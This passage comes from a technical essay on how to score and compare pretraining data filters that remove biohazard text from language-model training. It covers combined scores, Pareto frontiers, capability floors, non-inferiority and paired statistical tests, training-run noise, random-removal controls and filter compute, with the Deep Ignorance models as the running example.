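where the sum runs over measures M such as accuracy, speed, memory saved and fairness. AMRS is the average marginal rate of substitution, an exchange rate that the platform estimates from the entrants. It sorts them by performance on the main task, divides the gap in M between neighbors by their gap in performance, drops any minus sign, and averages the results. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other measures share the rest, because equal weights would favor degenerate models that are fast and small but inaccurate.

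On sentiment analysis, a baseline that always gives the most common answer got a combined score of 57.9, compared with 57.4 for FastText, a simple trained classifier. The baseline was right far less often, but it got full marks for fairness and robustness because its answers never change. When users gave more weight to speed and memory, FastText rose from last place to third.

Adding models also changes the rates. Applied to the six Deep Ignorance models, with MMLU as the performance measure, Dynaboard's method would value one point of MMLU at about 27 points of hazard. Most of that comes from the tiny MMLU gap between the unfiltered model and the strong/weak model, and without strong/weak the figure would be about 11. *Dynaboard* presents its rates as a starting point for users to adjust, which is reasonable for memory and speed. For hazard, the rate would only reflect the tradeoffs past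 filters happened to make, so it wouldn't show how much performance a reduction in hazard is worth.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, also derive their trade-off from the methods under comparison. They mark the Pareto-optimal results, then rank methods by Mahalanobis distance to an ideal point:

D = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

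Here v holds a method's forget and retain rates, μ is the ideal of forgetting everything and retaining everything, and Σ is the covariance of all the methods' results. Dividing by the covariance makes a measure count for less when its scores vary widely. In one comparison, random selection of training data left a forget rate of 0.440, where lower is better, against 0.098 for Liu and colleagues' method. Random selection still scored as closest to the ideal because it led slightly on retention, 0.506 against 0.476. A safety benchmark should not use a scoring rule that gives hazard less weight when methods differ widely on it.

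### Scores from unlearning contests

*TOFU* (2024), a benchmark in which models must forget invented authors, keeps two axes. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's answers with those of a model that never saw the authors, so a high value means the test can't tell them apart. Model utility combines nine scores x₁ to x₉ in a harmonic mean:

utility = 9 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₉)

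If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.45. The harmonic mean therefore drops sharply when one subject is badly damaged, which would suit a capability axis made of several tests. *TOFU* gives a good reason for the second axis, because a model that outputs gibberish can get high forget quality. Such a model assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, and only its low utility reveals the problem. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still reports the two scores separately.

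Single scores are also common in unlearning. *NoMUS*, which *Attack and Reset for Unlearning* (2024) uses, combines utility and forgetting with an explicit weight. The contest that Triantafillou and colleagues ran at the NeurIPS 2023 conference drew more than 1,100 teams and used a product:

score = F × (retain accuracy / R₁) × (test accuracy / R₂)

F measures how hard it is to tell the unlearned model from one retrained without the deleted data, and R₁ and R₂ are the retrained model's accuracies. The score includes utility twice, so a 10% loss on both kinds of data lowers it by 19%. The entry with the best F had pruned 99% of the weights and lost the most from the utility adjustment. The organizers rejected any method that took more than about a fifth of the time retraining takes.

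*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that combined an average score with a minimum MMLU accuracy. The final score was the mean of three numbers: a harmonic mean of 12 tests of forgetting and retention, a privacy score for resisting attacks that detect removed text, and MMLU accuracy. For the larger of two models, entries with MMLU accuracy below 0.371, or 75% of the original model's, could not win.

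| Team | Forgetting and retention | Privacy | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 |

Without the floor, a model that had lost almost all its MMLU knowledge would have won. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team's own account, reports that the model's MMLU score fell 46%, to barely above guessing. A frontier would have been no better for choosing a winner, because none of the six entries dominates another on the three measures.

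The floor was set at three quarters of the original model's accuracy, but a model scoring exactly that, 0.371, keeps only about half of the original's margin above guessing. Most entries finished above the floor, in a separate cluster from those below it, and Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams tuned their methods to stop just before accuracy fell below the floor. Even the winning entry reportedly produced garbage in response to some prompts.

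### Leaderboards that plot accuracy against cost

Several recent leaderboards for AI agents publish frontiers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) plots accuracy against cost so that users can choose by budget. On one science benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the price. Neither model dominates, and a user with many routine tasks might well choose o4-mini because it is cheaper.

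*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) describes Game Arena, a leaderboard that ranks 39 models by a single skill rating. It also lists each model's cost per turn and marks the models on the frontier of rating and cost. Claude Fable 5.2 is third by rating but isn't marked, because Gemini 4 Argon has a higher rating and costs about half as much. GPT-6.1 Sol is marked despite ranking sixth, because it costs less than any of the five models above it.

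In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) use such data to look for the most accurate agent within each of three cost limits. They also found that most steps along the frontiers were too small to confirm with the available tasks, and filter benchmarks have the same problem.

A frontier is easier to use when its second axis is cost rather than hazard. Users know roughly what a dollar is worth to them and what their budget is, so they can decide from the plot alone. Few developers could name the WMDP score they need, so a filter benchmark has to include more guidance than an unmarked frontier.

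### A frontier with a floor and a range of weights

One compromise is for organizers to declare a capability floor and a range of plausible weights before anyone submits a filter, then publish both scores for every entrant and mark the frontier. They also state which filter wins at each weight in the range. If the same filter wins at every weight, the report headlines it as the overall winner. Otherwise, the report lists each winner and the weights at which it wins.

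On the Deep Ignorance models, strong/weak would score best across a declared range of 0.1 to 3 MMLU points per hazard point. If the range were 0.1 to 10, strong/weak would score best up to 3.35 and strong/strong above that. Reporting both winners is less tidy than picking one weight but more honest, because developers can see that preferring the stricter filter means valuing a hazard point at more than 3.35 MMLU points.

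Choosing a range is itself a value judgment, but the claim that a hazard point is worth between 0.1 and 3 MMLU points is much easier to defend than the claim that it is worth exactly 1. Organizers could ask developers and biosecurity specialists for their own rates and set a range that covers most of the answers. Publishing the raw scores would let anyone whose rate falls outside the range work out their own winner.

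The floor needs more care because it alone can decide the result. Requiring a model to keep 95% of the unfiltered model's above-chance MMLU score would set the floor at 43.92. That would exclude strong/strong, which a developer releasing model weights might want, and weak/weak, which falls short by about two questions. A 90% floor, at 42.93, would include all six. The floor should be low enough to exclude only models that nearly everyone would reject, so that ordinary trade-offs depend on the combined score's weights. It should also use a chance-corrected score, to avoid SemEval's accidental leniency.

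Using a range of weights still misses some results on the frontier. On the cloze frontier, for example, weak/strong does not have the best combined score at any weight, but it has the highest capability under any hazard ceiling from 25.19 up to 25.74. Organizers should therefore also list the best filter at several hazard ceilings. A contest that needs prizes could award one at each ceiling, much as *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* proposes several cost limits for different kinds of users.

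## How large a difference must be, and what must be held equal

Weak/weak would miss a capability floor set at 95% of the unfiltered model's above-chance MMLU score by about two questions. A different set of questions, or a second training run with the same filter, could easily reverse that result. A benchmark therefore needs uncertainty estimates for its scores. It also needs controls, because a filtered model may score lower for reasons unrelated to which documents the filter removed.

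### No significant drop and no drop larger than a margin

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any of their capability tests. A drop is statistically significant if one that large would rarely arise by chance between two equally capable models. If a study finds no significant drop, either filtering did no harm or the test had too few questions to detect it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends that anyone claiming "the same accuracy for less" run a non-inferiority test instead.

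Before seeing any results, the researcher declares a margin, the largest drop that would not matter in practice. The test starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by more than this margin, which, as *Suitability Filter* (2025) points out, reverses the usual assumption of no difference. The researcher rejects it only if the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of true drops that fit the data reasonably well, lies below the margin. Here are four invented filters and a margin of three points:

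| Filter | Measured drop | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Drop under 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 to 7 | No | Not shown |
| B | 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 | No | Yes |
| C | 2 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 6 | 2.5 to 9.5 | Yes | Not shown |

A paper could describe both A and B as causing "no significant drop", although A may have lowered scores by seven points. C did real but tolerable harm. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports actual cases like C: four models scored detectably higher in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points, well within a ten-point margin.

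In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, the strong/strong model scored 1.71 points below the unfiltered model on MMLU. With 14,079 questions, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of a difference due to chance) is about 0.59 points, which gives a 95% interval from 0.5 to 2.9. The drop is statistically significant, and its interval falls within a three-point margin but not a two-point one. The strong/weak model's drop was 0.10 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.3, which falls within both margins. These intervals account only for the choice of questions, so the true uncertainty is larger.

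The margin should depend on how large a loss would matter to a developer. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses three points, which is less than the smallest gain from moving up to the next larger model, 5.2 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two points and openly gives the reason, which is that its 2,000 test items were too few to detect a smaller difference. But this bases the margin on the test's precision instead of on the harm a loss would do. For a model that scores 45% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, two points are a tenth of the above-chance score, which some developers would find too much to lose.

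A report can also publish the tightest margin its data support and let readers compare it with their own, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. That margin would be the upper end of each interval, 1.3 points for strong/weak and 2.9 points for strong/strong.

### What pairing by question gains

MMLU's two biology subjects are a better place to look for collateral removal than the whole exam, but they have only 454 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for the error. A model with accuracy a on n questions has a standard error of

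SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

which is 2.3 points at 45% accuracy. Treating two models' errors as independent gives a standard error of 3.3 points for the difference between them. The 95% interval then extends 6.5 points either way, so a measured fall of six points isn't significant. If the true fall were six points, this comparison would miss it more than half the time.

Both models answer the same questions, though, and tend to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the questions where the models disagree. Suppose the results are:

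| | Filtered model right | Filtered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model right | 122 | 82 |
| Unfiltered model wrong | 55 | 195 |

The filtered model lost 82 questions and gained 55, a net fall of 27 questions, or 5.9 points. If b is the number lost and c the number gained, the standard error of the fall is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

or 2.6 points instead of 3.3. The interval now runs from 0.9 to 11.0 points, so the fall is significant. The exact McNemar test, which both *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs* and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* use, gives the same verdict: if filtering made no difference, the 137 disagreements would split this unevenly only about 3% of the time.

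Pairing helps most when two models rarely disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 paired comparisons of compressed models from public records. On MMLU, a typical pair disagreed on 14% of the questions. Singh's formula for the number of questions needed is

n = (2.49 × √d / m)²

where d is the share of disagreements and m is the margin. It assumes no true drop and gives the test an 80% chance of success. With d at 14% and a two-point margin, n is about 2,164, compared with 7,727 for an unpaired test.

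Separately trained models probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy. If they disagree on 30% of questions, as in the invented example, a two-point margin needs about 4,600 questions. MMLU's 454 biology questions can support a margin of only 6.4 points, which is almost a third of the 20 points by which a model scoring 45% beats chance. A claim that filtering left biology knowledge intact therefore needs a much larger biology test.

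A paired test also needs each model's answer to each question, which few papers publish. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model matched its original. None came with a declared margin or with question-by-question results for the tests it relied on. The *Deep Ignorance* models are public, so anyone can rerun the questions and save the answers.

### Training the same model twice

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the noise in a test score into prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise is close to zero on a multiple-choice exam that takes the model's most probable letter as its answer. Neither kind includes the variation from retraining the model with a different random seed, which determines the initial parameters and often the order of the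 data.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 pretraining datasets at 14 sizes, completing three runs per dataset at one billion parameters. On most tests, the standard deviation between runs on the same data reached two accuracy points for some datasets. With that much variation, two single runs could differ by five points by chance.

Few groups can repeat large runs, but organizers can find the unreliable tests without training anything extra, by comparing scores across the last few checkpoints of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the initial parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. The tests that varied most between these runs also varied most between the last few checkpoints of a single run. On MMLU, checkpoint noise was between 0.6% and 2.3% of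 the score, depending on the model, or 0.3 to 1.0 points at 45% accuracy.

That figure may understate the variation between runs, because the learning rate in the final stage of *Deep Ignorance* falls to zero, which makes the last checkpoints nearly identical.

Suppose repeated runs vary by one point and paired models disagree on 30% of questions. Adding the two variances gives these standard errors for a difference between two filters. (The sum counts a little of the variation twice, so it errs on the cautious side.)

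| Test | Error from questions alone | With one run per filter | With three runs per filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 biology questions | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| All 14,079 MMLU questions | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Extra training runs barely reduce the uncertainty in the biology scores, so the money is better spent on writing more questions. MMLU as a whole already has plenty of questions, and only more runs will help. Strong/strong's drop of 1.71 points is clearly significant if we count only the variation between questions, but it is little more than one standard error once we include the variation between runs.

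Changing how a test is scored can also reduce noise. Instead of counting right answers, Heineman and colleagues measured bits per byte, the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by its length. They checked how often 150-million-parameter models ranked two datasets in the same order as one-billion-parameter models. Agreement rose from 74% to 95% on HellaSwag and from 89% to 92% on MMLU, but didn't improve on PIQA. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints also helped on most tests.

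They also found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects separated datasets more reliably than the full exam did. Organizers of a filter benchmark should be careful about selecting subjects this way, because a subject that separates ordinary web datasets well may be unrelated to what a safety filter removes.

In *DataDecide*, ranking datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which dataset would produce the better one-billion-parameter model for about 80% of pairs. Those datasets came from different sources or had undergone very different selection. Two safety filters that disagree about a few percent of the text should produce closer scores, so small models will probably misrank them more often.

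### Two sets of scores for one unfiltered model

O'Brien and colleagues give the unfiltered model's scores twice, once in their main results and once as the starting point for the experiment with extra multiple-choice training. The two sets differ:

| Test | Unfiltered, main results | Unfiltered, second table | Strong/weak, main results | Strong/weak, second table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.92 | 45.70 | 44.82 | 44.74 |
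| PIQA | 76.44 | 76.55 | 76.88 | 76.66 |
| LAMBADA | 47.08 | 51.87 | 54.05 | 54.10 |
| HellaSwag | 55.75 | 55.22 | 55.78 | 55.84 |
| Average | 56.05 | 57.34 | 57.88 | 57.84 |

In the second table, strong/weak's lead on the average shrinks from 1.83 points to 0.50, and its MMLU loss grows from 0.10 points to 0.96. The interval for that loss would reach 2.1 points, so strong/weak would no longer pass a two-point margin.

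The pattern suggests a specific cause rather than noise. Strong/weak's scores moved by no more than 0.22 points, about what one would expect from rerunning the same tests on the same model. A change in scoring can have a large effect. Singh raised one model's score on a set of math problems from 23% to 57% just by changing the rule for extracting its answers. But a new scoring rule here should have moved strong/weak's scores as well.

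The more likely explanation is that the two tables used different weights for the unfiltered model. An earlier checkpoint would explain the LAMBADA score, which falls sharply during the final training stage, but not the MMLU score, which rises during that stage and is higher in the second table. A separate run of the final stage fits better, although the discussion around the second table doesn't mention one. Scoring all 11 checkpoints that EleutherAI has released from the final stage would show whether any matches.

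If the two tables report separate runs of the unfiltered model, the 4.8-point difference between them on LAMBADA is the study's only measurement of run-to-run variation, and it is worryingly large. Until someone establishes whether the runs were separate, a frontier should show both versions of the unfiltered model.

The hazard scores also differ between tables. Strong/strong answered 307 of the 868 multiple-choice questions correctly in the main results but 301 in the breakdown of guessable questions. That six-question discrepancy is larger than the one-question gap between strong/strong and weak/weak, so the gap is not evidence of a real difference.

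### Showing an uncertain frontier

A chart can show each filter as a cross, with a confidence interval on each axis. Two filters may detectably differ in a paired comparison even if their crosses overlap, though readers tend to assume such filters are indistinguishable. Plotting each filter's difference from the unfiltered model, with paired intervals, uses the data better, but comparing two filters with each other still requires an interval for the difference between them.

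Crosses don't show how close a filter is to losing its place on the frontier. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs* reports a margin for each model on its accuracy and energy frontier, which is how much the model's energy use could rise before another model dominated it. By the same measure, strong/strong's hazard average could rise by 0.48 points before strong/weak dominated it. Weak/weak is off the frontier, but about three more wrong answers on the multiple-choice hazard test would put it on. The paper headlines an energy difference only if its margin exceeds the variation between repeated measurements or if the repeats cover that difference directly. Filter benchmarks could adopt a similar rule.

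Resampling takes both axes into account at once:

1. Draw a new set of questions at random from each test, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for every model so that the comparison stays paired.
2. If a filter has several training runs, draw from those as well.
3. Recalculate all the scores and find the frontier.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and report the share of draws in which each filter is undominated.

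Without question-by-question answers, the published *Deep Ignorance* scores allow only a rough version. The shares below treat the errors as independent and include only the error that comes from having a limited number of questions.

| Filter | On the frontier of published averages? | Approximate share undominated |
|---|---|---|
| Strong/weak | Yes | 93% |
| Weak/weak | No | 54% |
| Strong/strong | Yes | 44% |
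| Weak/strong | No | 20% |
| Extra-weak/extra-weak | No | Under 1% |
| Unfiltered | No | Under 1% |

Weak/weak is undominated more often than strong/strong, even though only strong/strong is on the published frontier. This is because weak/weak has nearly the best capability average, while strong/strong depends on having the lowest hazard score. Using the unfiltered model's scores from the second table raises the share of cases in which that model is undominated to about 11%.

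These shares measure how often a filter is undominated across the draws, not the probability that it is good. Two identical filters would each be undominated in about 75% of draws, because each would look better than the other on both axes by chance in a quarter of them. A sensible chart would mark strong/weak as firmly on the frontier, the next three as uncertain and the last two as dominated.

### Controls for the amount and kind of text

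Even a precisely measured difference can be attributed to the wrong cause, because filtering can lower a score by leaving less distinct text or a different mix of subjects, as well as by removing particular documents. Training every model on the same number of tokens equalizes compute, but not the amount of distinct text or the mix of subjects.

Removing text at random separates these causes. One control removes as many tokens as the filter did, chosen at random from the whole dataset. Another removes the same number at random from the same sources and sciences as the filtered documents. The scores in this example are invented:

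| Training data | Biology score | Change from the row above | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 50.0 | – | – |
| Random text removed | 49.8 | −0.2 | Less text, more repetition |
| Random text from the same sciences removed | 48.5 | −1.3 | Less science overall |
| Filtered | 46.0 | −2.5 | The documents the filter chose |
| Filtered, with replacement text | 48.0 | +2.0 | What the replacement restores |

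Comparing only the first and fourth rows would attribute the whole four-point loss to which documents the filter removed, when a third of it comes from training on less science text. The hazard score also needs a random-removal baseline, because removing virology papers at random will lower it somewhat, and a filter should lower it more.

The controls should match the length of the removed documents as well as their number. A long document is more likely to contain two terms from a blocklist, so a filter that removes 8.42% of documents may remove a larger share of the tokens.

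None of the 18 *Deep Ignorance* models had text removed at random, and the list includes no repeated run of any setting. With one run per row, most of the steps in the example would also be too small to confirm. Organizers could run the controls on small models, with several seeds, and measure loss on biology papers instead of exam accuracy.

The text that replaces filtered documents matters at least as much. O'Brien and colleagues filtered strong/weak's final stage and then refilled it. Kyle O'Brien later called the replacement strategy a subtle but important setting, and reported that replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology text offset most of the loss of benign knowledge. Some of the difference between strong/weak and strong/strong may therefore come from the refill rather than the looser filter.

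If entrants choose the text that replaces what they filter out, a benchmark will partly rank them on their skill at finding good biology text, which is useful to developers but separate from filtering. Organizers could instead refill every entrant's dataset from one reserve pool, screened in advance for hazardous text, and match the subjects of the text each filter removed. A separate ranking without any refill would show how much each filter reduces capability on its own.

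### The filter's own compute

Running a filter takes compute that could have gone into training. O'Brien and colleagues break down the total for the weak filter in both stages, in units of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations:

| Step | Operations (10¹⁹) |
|---|---|
| Labeling web pages with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.5 |
| Writing synthetic examples for the classifier | 13.3 |
| Training the classifier | 0.6 |
| Filtering the main-stage data | 6.9 |
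| Filtering the final-stage data | 0.8 |

The reported total for filtering is 0.83% of the compute for one training run, or 0.61% for strong/weak, which uses only the blocklist in the main stage. If loss falls with compute at the slow rate typical of language models, spending that 0.83% on more training would lower loss by well under 0.1%.

Filtering looks larger relative to training when measured in GPU time rather than arithmetic operations. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours if all of them were busy throughout. Training one model took 15,632 GPU-hours, so filtering used about 18% as much GPU time. Counting arithmetic operations leaves out idle hardware and the blocklist's word searches, which run on CPUs.

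About 70% of the operations went into building the classifier, which takes the same amount of compute however much text it later filters. For a 500-million-parameter benchmark model trained on 50 billion tokens, building and running this filter would take roughly as much compute as the training. Reporting the filter's compute as a percentage of that small run would make a practical filter look wasteful. Organizers should publish the compute used to build the filter, the compute per billion tokens filtered, and the processor-hours, so that developers can work out the filter's share of compute for a model of their own size.

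### What developers disclose

Model cards and system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model, rarely contain enough to apply any of these checks. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that the card for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, reports filtering for safety. They found that no provider, including OpenAI, had given the filtering method, the amount of text removed or a precise measure of the effect on capabilities. The documents they cite include Google's report on Gemma 3 and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

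A reader of such a card can't tell whether the filter removed 0.1% or 10% of the data. Strong capability scores also don't show whether filtering reduced capability, unless the card includes scores from an unfiltered model.

Developers have reasons for saying little. O'Brien and colleagues mention competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from describing their pretraining data. Training an unfiltered twin of a flagship model would also be prohibitively expensive. Neither reason rules out a statement like this invented one:

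> The filter removed 4% of tokens, which we replaced with general biology text. In three pairs of one-billion-parameter runs, biology accuracy fell by 1.2 points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.3), within our declared margin of three points. Filtering used 0.5% of training compute.

It reveals almost nothing about where the data came from. It wouldn't prove that the flagship model lost as little capability, because a filter's effect changes with model size, but it would at least let outsiders compare different developers' filters.
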